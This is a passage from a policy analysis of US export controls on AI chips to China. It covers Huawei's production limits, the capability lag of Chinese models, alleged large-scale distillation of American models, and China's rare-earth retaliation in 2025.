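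The stock has grown since. The Institute for Progress's forecast for rented chips implies a total of just over four million by the end of 2026.

### Why memory limits Huawei more than factories do

Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and Epoch AI's analysis of the company's roadmap expects 1.5 million in 2026. Together they have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's output for the year is about 23 million. Epoch AI built its estimate from the memory available for each type of chip:

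| Chip | Units in 2026 | Rough H100-equivalents | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 | Slower, cheaper memory, probably from the Chinese company CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 330,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese firm, XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Chips with foreign memory account for about two-fifths of Huawei's computing power, and chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory for only about a seventh. The processors in Huawei's earlier chips were often foreign too. Huawei used a shell company to get more than 2.9 million Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) from TSMC. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 Ascend 910Bs, with one die each, and 650,000 910Cs, with two, which would have needed about 1.9 million dies. TSMC could therefore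 have supplied the dies for all of them, though Patel and colleagues think that some came from SMIC. A large part of China's stock of "domestic" chips at the end of 2025 combined Taiwanese dies with Korean memory.

SMIC now has to make the dies, and its main difficulty is yield, the share of dies that work. Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to contain one. If D is the number of defects per square millimeter and A is the area of the die, then

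yield = e^(−D × A)

Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip with an area of 137 square millimeters and an assumed yield of 70%, which implies a defect density (D) of about 0.0026 per square millimeter. At that density, the yield would be about 12% for a die of 800 square millimeters, close to the largest that lithography machines can print, and 18% for the dies in the Ascend 910C, which measure about 665 square millimeters. Huawei cut the dies to about 400 square millimeters in the Ascend 950, which would double the yield to 35% but makes the chip slower. The 950 has about half the speed of an H100 on 8-bit numbers, and Huawei's newest chip therefore has weaker specifications than its predecessor.

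Even at these yields, SMIC probably has enough capacity for Huawei's Ascend chips. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated that it could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. One wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 square millimeters, of which about 50 would work, enough for 25 Ascend 950s. Epoch AI expects 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, which would take about 3,600 wafers a month, or 6% of SMIC's advanced capacity. Phone chips and other Chinese designers' AI chips compete for the rest, and Huawei is also building its own factories.

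HBM is much scarcer. Chinese companies accumulated about 13 million foreign stacks before the American controls took effect, enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects the stacks to run out in 2026. CXMT is the obvious replacement supplier. It is the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary memory, with 10% of global revenue, but HBM also needs thousands of tiny vertical wires connecting its layers. *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, an October 2026 Reuters report in The Standard, puts the yield of CXMT's newest HBM at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix.

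Small differences per layer are enough to cause that gap. If stacking were the only source of losses and each stack had eight layers, a 25% yield would mean CXMT gets each layer right about 84% of the time, and a 70% yield would mean about 96%. CXMT could therefore improve quickly once it solves a few process problems. It planned to begin limited production by the end of 2026, with performance closer to the previous generation of HBM.

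Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 may be too high. In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) wrote in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named its supplier. Some of the memory that Epoch AI attributes to CXMT could have been smuggled. Beijing evidently regards HBM as the tightest constraint. According to Patel and colleagues, it asked Washington to relax the HBM controls during the 2025 trade talks but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

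### Lithography without EUV

Without EUV machines, SMIC prints its finest layers by exposing them several times with DUV light, which takes longer and creates more chances for error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase this density by only about 20%, and expects SMIC to remain at the equivalent of 5 nanometers at best until the end of the decade.

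China has made more progress with DUV machines than with EUV. Li (2026) reported in July 2026, in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, that China had begun to produce its own immersion DUV machines and was moving toward limited commercial use. If these machines prove reliable, the Institute for Progress's proposed ban on foreign immersion DUV machines will become less effective each year that governments delay it. Their reliability is very uncertain, however. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, says China announced a DUV machine some years ago, but he has yet to hear of a factory using it in mass production.

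Ahn was speaking to Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, about a newer announcement. In October 2026, the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex unveiled a prototype EUV light source made with 90% Chinese components. It produces 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, while ASML's production machines have used sources of 250 watts or more. An EUV machine also needs extremely smooth mirrors and a stage that moves the wafer with almost no error. The company promises a commercial product in three to five years. The experts Jo consulted doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade, and suspect that the publicity is meant to attract funding and persuade Washington that its controls are pointless.

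Other evidence suggests a somewhat shorter wait. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen, with help from former ASML engineers, had built a full prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. Epoch AI expects Chinese EUV machines after 2030. Korean experts have some reason to play down a competitor to Korean factories, but ASML took many years to go from a prototype to mass production, even with suppliers that China does not have.

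### Forecasts of Huawei's output

In McGuire's high case, Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, but its output of computing power falls from 5% of Nvidia's to 4% and then 2%. His median case assumes half as many chips, which brings Huawei's output down to 1% of Nvidia's in 2027. The high case now looks closer to the truth, since both Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei made about 800,000 chips in 2025. Epoch AI's figure for 2026, 1.5 million chips, is midway between the two cases.

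Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026. With only Chinese HBM and no smuggling, they thought it could make 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They also calculated that SMIC could supply dies for more than five million if memory were unlimited. Expressed as shares of Nvidia's 2026 output, using Epoch AI's figures, the forecasts compare as follows:

| Forecast | Condition | Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's |
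|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | One million chips in 2026, two million in 2027 | Under 3%, falling to 1% in 2027 |
| McGuire, high case | Two million, then four million | 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
| Patel and colleagues | Chinese HBM only | About 1% in 2026 |
| Patel and colleagues | Unlimited HBM | About 17% in 2026 |
| Epoch AI | All sources of memory | Just under 4% in 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese HBM only | About 0.5% in 2026, 1% in 2028 |
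| Epoch AI | Chinese HBM plus ten times as much smuggled | About 11% in 2028 |

The forecasts disagree mainly about memory. Epoch AI's last case would require over $40 billion of smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in a single year, which Epoch considers implausible.

If Huawei relied on Chinese HBM alone, Nvidia would have nearly 200 times as much computing power in 2026, because it has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have only 11 times as much memory but to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which would narrow the gap to about 100 times. By then, CXMT's expansion would have solved much of Huawei's memory problem, but SMIC's older process would have become the bigger obstacle.

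Huawei plans to get around that obstacle by stacking one layer of logic on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It introduced the technique in a phone chip in 2026, plans its first folded Ascend for 2030, and aims for the density of a 1.4-nanometer process in 2031. Both layers have to work, so two phone dies with a 70% yield make a good pair about half the time, but two dies of 800 square millimeters would make one only about 1% of the time. Nvidia is likely to stack denser dies in 2028.

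Epoch AI found that most of the machines for joining two layers are outside export controls, including those from the Austrian firm EV Group and the Dutch firm Besi. China's share of Besi's revenue rose from 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Governments could restrict these machines now, before Huawei has learned to use them at scale.

Ma (2026) reports in the state newspaper *Global Times*, in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, that Huawei has brought the Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027. A better chip would give Huawei more computing power from each stack of memory, but not more stacks.

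In a scenario for 2030 that is optimistic for China, in which its memory production expands greatly, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. Nvidia would still be far ahead, but China would add nearly as much computing power each year as the whole world owned at the end of 2025.

China already has too much computing power for an agreement that sets a fixed limit. The haven's training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needed about 37,000 H100s, and Huawei makes chips with that much rated computing power in about 15 days. The Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM would alone be enough for three such runs at once. However, Huawei's software wastes more of a chip's capacity than Nvidia's does. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Better software could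 solve this, and supplier states cannot withhold software that Chinese engineers write themselves.

### A larger share of a smaller market

Epoch AI reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the leading source of AI computing power in China, and that China's share of the world's stock has declined. Both can happen at once because Chinese chipmakers can gain share at home when China imports fewer chips, even as production elsewhere reduces China's share of the world total.

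If Huawei supplied 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Chinese companies received about 100,000 H200s, Huawei's share of the market was about 90%. If Beijing had also admitted the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, Huawei's share would have been 56% with the same production, and Chinese developers would have had over 60% more new computing power. These calculations exclude smuggled chips and those from smaller Chinese designers.

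Nvidia's output of computing power meanwhile grew much faster. Huawei went from 800,000 chips to 1.5 million, while Nvidia went from 4.5 million to 5.9 million and moved to far more powerful designs. On 4-bit numbers, Nvidia's leading chip is about seven times as fast as the Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to reach 17.5 in 2027. The controls may therefore be working as Washington intended, despite headlines about Huawei's victory over Nvidia in China.

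### Did the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

China was trying to make its own chips well before the 2022 controls, which critics argue gave it a reason to build what it used to buy. In 2014 it set up a national chip fund of about 139 billion yuan, and in 2015 its Made in China 2025 plan called for domestic suppliers to provide 70% of core components and materials within ten years. A second fund of about 204 billion yuan followed in 2019 and a third of 344 billion in 2024. CXMT was founded in 2016, and Huawei launched its first large Ascend chip in 2019.

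CXMT's growth is good evidence that China wants to make its own chips even when it can buy them abroad. Chinese companies could buy ordinary memory from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron throughout this period, yet the state still paid for a competitor, which now has a tenth of the global market. The controls made CXMT's work harder by restricting the machines it could buy.

Huawei is the best example for the argument that denial pushes China to build its own chip industry. Patel and colleagues found that its spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. It also created its own equipment company, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines. Before Washington cut it off from TSMC in 2020, Huawei had little reason to own factories. Such a sudden change is hard to explain without the denial, though the American measures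 against Huawei itself probably mattered more than the general rules of October 2022.

The controls also gave Chinese chipmakers more customers. Developers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips have to get Huawei's Ascend chips to work, and the faults they find help Huawei improve its software. But if memory supply limits production, more customers do not lead to more chips in the short run. The Standard reports that Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised their prices by 20% to 50% in 2026 as memory costs complicated their expansion plans. Extra demand from the ban on Nvidia's chips would have raised those prices further without producing many more chips.

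Refusing to sell China finished chips such as the H100 increases demand for Huawei's Ascends, while refusing to sell HBM and EUV machines limits how many Ascends Huawei can make. Patel and colleagues' two scenarios for 2026 give some idea of that limit, with 300,000 chips under the HBM controls and more than five million without them. With free access to foreign memory, China would have been less self-sufficient but had far more computing power. An agreement meant to slow a major power would do better to start with machines and memory than with chips.

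Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, so it is hard to tell why Beijing restricted the H200 after Washington offered it. China might have intended to replace Nvidia all along, or it might have learned from years of being denied chips not to depend on an American license. When Beijing refused the weaker H20, McGuire suggested that it was holding out for something better. That was plausible in 2025, but it fits less well with Beijing leaving 600,000 much stronger chips in Hong Kong while Chinese companies were short of computing power.

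Production figures so far don't show whether denying AI chips can restrain China, because so much of Huawei's output contained dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpiles of these parts in 2026. From 2027, its output will depend mostly on the Chinese chipmakers SMIC and CXMT and on smuggled parts.

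## What Chinese developers have built with fewer chips

An agreement to limit dangerous AI would restrict the models that states train, so the test of chip denial is how far Chinese models have fallen behind. Chip counts measure that gap only indirectly. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, but the best American models are only months ahead.

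### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from dozens of tests into one scale. American companies have built every model at the top of it since 2023. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months.

Other analysts compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is nearly the same comparison because the best open-weight models are now Chinese and the best closed ones American. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, up from three in October 2025. The blogger yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis and found in June that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, matched an American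 model released 3.4 months earlier. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a cyber lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 in October 2026.

Some of this spread comes from how analysts count. They usually measure the time from when an American model first reached a Chinese model's score to the Chinese model's release. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released on April 20, 2026, scores 151.6 in a table from Epoch AI. The first American model to beat that was Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 in November 2025, giving a lag of five months. But GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August, and a straight line between the two American scores reaches 151.6 in late September,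 giving a lag of almost seven months.

The gap in points also suggests a lag of about seven months. Open models trailed by an average of 8 points in early 2026, and Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The lag was probably closer to seven months than to four, though Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 alone is 11 points wide.

The most recent scores show a larger gap. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47. In June the leaders had 60 and 51. Artificial Analysis has changed its method since then, so the gap may not have doubled.

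These measurements cover only publicly available models. American companies often withhold their best models for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead for this reason. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, has warned that the gap may be widening because of unreleased American models, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Public tests may also overstate Chinese models' abilities, since developers can tune for them. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compared public and private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may arise because private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which can worsen their performance.

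Test scores also don't measure how many people a developer can serve. Chinese companies have far fewer chips for running their models, and Alibaba's chief executive expects his company's shortage to grow over the next two years, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Some of this shortage is hard to see because foreign companies run Chinese open-weight models on their own chips.

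For an agreement that sets a fixed limit, the absolute capability of Chinese models matters more than their rank. A model half a year behind the frontier can evidently do serious damage. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that one such model, GLM-5.3, could turn security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users into working attacks. It did this for six releases at about $1,000 each.

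### How a small lag fits a large shortage of chips

Each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a large advantage in chips produces a modest lead in time. The Institute for Progress estimates that the 16-fold American advantage, which already allows for the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, should be worth about 13 months, as ChinaTalk reports. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3¼ months:

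months of lead = 3.25 × log₂(American computing power ÷ Chinese computing power)

The growth rates used earlier give a similar result. If the computing power used in frontier training runs grows fivefold a year and better methods make it three times as effective, effective computing power grows 15-fold a year. A 16-fold advantage then equals a lead of about a year, or about ten months if methods improve sixfold.

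The chip shortage alone would therefore put China about a year behind, but the observed lag is about half that. Chinese developers must be making up the difference in other ways, and Epoch AI's estimates of training runs suggest that efficiency is one of them.

| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated FLOP in training | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147.4 |
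| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 five and a half months later, with about an eleventh of the computing power. General progress in methods would have roughly halved the computing power needed in that time. These figures cover only final training runs, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that Zhipu and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, use more computing power on experiments than on final runs. The figures also leave out any computing power that an American company used to generate answers that Chinese developers later trained on.

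A training run the size of Kimi K2.5's takes about 2,100 H100s for 90 days, on the same assumptions as the haven's run. That is about 0.1% of the computing power inside China. A company with a few thousand good chips can train a strong model if it uses most of them for one project, though it will have few left for experiments and customers.

China as a whole does not concentrate its chips this way. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, describe an industry that divides its chips among dozens of developers, and mention a warning from Baidu's chief executive that China has too many language models. A government that pooled the chips could train much larger models. On paper, a run the size of Grok 4's would take about a tenth of the country's computing power, but pooling would be harder in practice because the chips are of many types and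 sit in different buildings.

Chinese developers also depend on American chips that the controls were meant to keep from them, including some they neither rent nor smuggle. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that in 2026 Chinese companies bought over a million Nvidia gaming and design graphics cards to use for AI. These cards fall just below the limits in the export rules.

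Followers also save on research, as the haven would. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months despite limited public information. According to ChinaTalk, followers can also buy training data and practice tasks a few months after the leaders do, for a fraction of the price. But Chinese researchers do original work too. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan pointed to published methods that American researchers recognize as real innovations, and to the large Chinese presence at NeurIPS, the main AI conference. Published innovations also help American developers, so they narrow the gap less than the effort behind them would suggest.

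### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described the disputed version as prompting one company's model to produce training data for a different model.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, saves the most computing power where training uses the most. Leading developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries hard problems many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American companies now use more than half of their computing power for such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A model that learns from finished solutions skips most of the failed attempts. DeepSeek trained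 a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

American companies say that Chinese competitors distill their models on a huge scale. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That month OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, Just Security reports. Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba, and in September it counted more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies over five months.

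The counts come from the accusers, and SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* labels them as allegations that nobody has independently verified. SCSP is a Washington think tank that favors stronger countermeasures. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for tighter chip controls. But a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that distilling American models has spread from universities into mainstream industry. The White House also sided with the accusers in April, issuing a memorandum that alleged industrial-scale campaigns based mainly in China, according to CNAS (2026).

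Chinese replies mostly defend distillation rather than address the alleged fraud. In talks with US officials in July, Chinese regulators called distillation standard practice. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) likewise calls it a widely accepted industry technique. Anthropic agrees that distillation itself is legitimate but objects to the false accounts and the breach of its terms. Toner describes that breach as a contractual violation.

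Analysts also disagree about how much distillation helps. The Institute for Progress estimates that it recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months by which the chip shortage should set China back. By the formula above, 6.5 months is two doublings, so 80,000 Hours compares distillation to a fourfold increase in chips. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

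The evidence for the 6.5-month estimate is thin. ChinaTalk reports that the Institute for Progress calibrated it on a few results, such as DeepSeek's experiments. The estimate also has to fit the overall American lead. If that lead is really nine months once unreleased models are counted, and chips alone would give a lead of 13, then distillation and all the other advantages of being a follower account for only four months.

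Several researchers think distillation gets too much credit. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) says that answers from frontier models give a new reasoning model an efficient start, but argues that they are not the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds the benefits very uneven, with large gains for skills a developer cannot train on its own, and says most distillation is ordinary cleaning and processing of data. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told his staff in July the company would not distill other companies' models, because distillation might keep closing the gap with them but would hardly let ByteDance overtake them. He acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result.

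Better evidence on how much distillation helps may come soon. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect harvesting, and Anthropic says early results suggest the measures cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If distillation shortens the Chinese lag by half a year, the lag should grow noticeably in 2027. But Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around the measures. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese gray market that resells access to Claude, and points out that American companies can hide a model's reasoning but not the code it writes for a customer. Chinese developers can test that code and train on whatever works.

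### Training and serving on Chinese chips

Training a large model on Chinese chips is much harder than running one for users. In training, one faulty chip or slow link can hold up thousands of other chips. Each copy of a model running for users needs only a small group of chips, so a fault affects only that group. Huawei's chips have more faults than Nvidia's, and the network in its largest system had less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's in 2025. Huawei's software dates from 2019, twelve years after Nvidia's, and developers complain of crashes and poor documentation.

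Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware. The first reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware was iFlytek's Spark 3.5, released in January 2024. A reasoning model, Spark X1, followed a year later. Huawei has trained models on its own Ascend chips, but its published runs used several thousand chips, while the largest American developers use hundreds of thousands. In 2025, ByteDance and Tencent planned to run models on Huawei chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

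Chinese chips have since made more progress in serving models. Global Times reports that vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, now supports DeepSeek V4-Pro on several Ascend systems. An analyst it quotes says that Ascend chips and those of Cambricon, another Chinese designer, can already handle many serving tasks. However, vLLM support does not show how many users DeepSeek serves on Ascend chips. For training, the best-documented case is still DeepSeek's failed attempt on Ascend chips.

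The restrictions on rented chips may now force Chinese developers to train on Chinese chips. Alibaba will increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head, and Ahmed reports that DeepSeek is moving to Ascend. A frontier model trained entirely on Chinese chips would matter more to an agreement than any number of models run on them after training, because it would show that denying China foreign chips could no longer stop it from building frontier models.

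### Forecasts for 2027

Ahmed expects the lag to grow to as much as nine months, and CNBC reported in late November that the gap could widen through 2027. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecom analyst, told Global Times that the gap could persist "for quite some time", though he thinks China can match or beat the United States in making AI cheap enough for wide use. Tencent's president has admitted that the company will train its models more slowly. Smaller developers such as Moonshot and Zhipu are more exposed to a slowdown because they lose money and need regular new models to attract investors.

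The opposite view was more common in the summer. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) argued in July that China had shown it could close the gap quickly even if American developers pulled ahead again. In June Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the most advanced American model, in early 2027. Tang Jie answered that it "won't take that long". Matching a June 2026 model in early 2027 would mean a lag of seven to nine months, which is about usual. Both men spoke before the rental rule and the latest defenses against distillation.

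After 2027, the outlook depends on Chinese factories. The Swiss bank UBS thinks Chinese companies could supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, though a larger share would not necessarily mean more chips. In the meantime, companies could find ways around the new rules, for example by renting chips in Kazakhstan or getting Beijing's permission to import the H200s stored in Hong Kong.

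### How much of the lag denial explains

The lag results from chip denial combined with American developers' other advantages, including an earlier start and much more money. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, and would have bought fewer chips than their American competitors even under free trade.

Changes in the gap over time do not clearly show the effect of denial either. SCSP's approximate readings of Epoch AI's index put the American lead at 26 points in September 2023, when Chinese companies could still legally buy chips nearly as good as the H100. The lead was 3 points in January 2025, after the rules had tightened, and 9 points that November. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 5 points. Chips take time to turn into models, so a rule's effects may appear a year or more later, but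 nobody could infer the dates of the American controls from these figures.

The formula for the lead allows a rough guess at how far denial set back the leading Chinese developers. If they would otherwise have had a quarter of American computing power instead of a sixteenth, they lost two doublings, or about 6.5 months. If they would have had an eighth, they lost about three months. Distillation may have recovered half of the lost time, leaving a net delay of roughly one and a half to three months. The starting ratios are guesses, and the formula would fail if capability stopped rising steadily with computing power.

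These contributions also can't be measured separately and added up, because distillation helps a developer more when it has few chips, and chips help more when it cannot distill. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish what China builds with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States, including smuggled chips and distilled outputs. They argue that the useful measure is how large the gap would be if American developers slowed down.

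An agreement to stop training stronger models would also need a measure of the gap between American and Chinese developers. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes a backward-looking gap, the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, from a forward-looking one, the time until the follower reaches the leader's present level. The published estimates measure the backward-looking gap. If American developers stopped training stronger models and China did not, China would have nothing newer to copy, and ChinaTalk estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States. So if China refused to join a halt, its developers might take a little over a year to reach the level at which the Americans had stopped, or about half that if copying the existing models were enough.

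## China's rare-earth controls and the cost of denying a major power

Denying goods to another country also harms the states that do it, and a large economy can add to that harm by withholding goods of its own. China did this in 2025 with rare-earth magnets, which almost no other country makes in quantity. Some car factories abroad slowed or stopped, and by November the United States had suspended one of its newest export rules in return for a pause in China's controls.

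### What the metals do

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements that are fairly common in the earth's crust but seldom concentrated enough to mine. They are so alike chemically that separating them is the hardest part of refining. The International Energy Agency's overview, *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, estimates that permanent magnets account for about 95% of rare-earth use by value. The strongest magnets combine iron and boron with neodymium and praseodymium, often with a little dysprosium or terbium to keep them working at high temperatures. These magnets make motors small and efficient, so manufacturers put them in electric cars, wind turbines, industrial machinery and weapons.

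Chip factories also depend on rare earths. Lithography machines use rare-earth magnets in the motors that precisely position the wafer. Some sputtering targets also contain rare earths. These are slabs of material that a machine bombards with ions to knock off atoms, which settle on the wafer as a thin film.

Rare earths make up less than 1% of a car's value, and the IEA calculates that tripling their price would make a car only 0.1% more expensive. Carmakers could easily have paid more in 2025, but they had trouble finding other suppliers.

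| Stage | China's share of world output, 2024 | Share of demand outside China in 2035 that existing producers elsewhere could meet, with planned expansions |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | 60% | About 50% |
| Refining | 91% | About 25% |
| Magnets | 94% | Well below 20% |

China's share of magnet production is about the same as TSMC's share of the most advanced chipmaking. It was only about 50% in 2005.

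### Retaliation in 2024 and 2025

China's first response was aimed directly at chip controls. In December 2024, the month Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These minerals are used in semiconductors and military equipment, and China produces 99% of the world's low-purity gallium, according to The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

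On April 4, 2025, days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. The list in Pillsbury's *China Suspends Export Controls* includes dysprosium and terbium, which are magnet additives, but not neodymium or praseodymium, the main rare earths in the magnets. Exports of the listed metals and magnets fell sharply in April and May. Carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere struggled to find magnets, and some cut production or closed plants temporarily. China then granted licenses and exports recovered, but magnets from other countries still cost much more than before the controls.

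On September 29, the United States widened its blacklist, the Entity List. Under the new Affiliates Rule, any company at least 50% owned by blacklisted companies faced the same restrictions as its owners (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Until then, a blacklisted company could often buy through an unlisted subsidiary. The rule probably mattered little for AI chips, because selling them to any company with a Chinese parent already required a license. It mattered more for equipment and parts that Washington withheld only from named companies.

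China answered ten days later with a much broader set of rules. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) notes that Beijing had adopted its own versions of three American tools:

- Under China's Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a foreign company would need Chinese permission to export listed magnets, targets or parts if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of their value. The usual American thresholds for foreign-made goods are 10% and 25%.
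- The notice also covered listed goods made abroad with Chinese mining, refining or magnet technology, much as the foreign direct product rule covers chips made with American tools.
- Subsidiaries at least 50% owned by a company on China's control lists would be refused along with their parent.

China's commerce ministry would decide case by case on rare-earth exports for making logic chips of 14 nanometers or smaller, for the machines that make them, and for AI research with potential military uses. It would in principle refuse exports for any military use. The rules gave Beijing a way to pressure the whole chip supply chain, including factories in Taiwan and South Korea.

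The IEA estimates that full enforcement of China's rare-earth controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, including over $1.5 trillion each in the United States and Europe. Cars account for more than $3 trillion of the total. These figures are closer to an upper bound than a forecast, because they count the value of the goods that depend on the metals. Factories would have had some stocks, and China would probably have granted some licenses, as it did in the spring.

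### What each side gave up

The rules on foreign-made goods never took effect. They were due to start on December 1, but Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. In November, China suspended the October rules and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. It also promised general licenses, which allow repeated shipments, for exports of rare earths and several other minerals to American users and their suppliers, according to The National Law Review. The April licensing system stayed in place.

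The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule after six weeks in force. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes this as a direct exchange for China's suspension of its rare-earth controls. The truce also covered tariffs, port fees and soybeans, so the effect of the rare-earth controls alone is hard to determine, but The Business Times credits them with helping to make Washington back down.

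The concession was limited. Washington kept its performance thresholds for AI chips and its controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines, which do the most to hold back Chinese production. It approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December, but Nvidia had also been lobbying for looser rules. China's retaliation clearly stopped an extension of American controls, but there is much less evidence that it reversed any older ones.

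### When the truce came due

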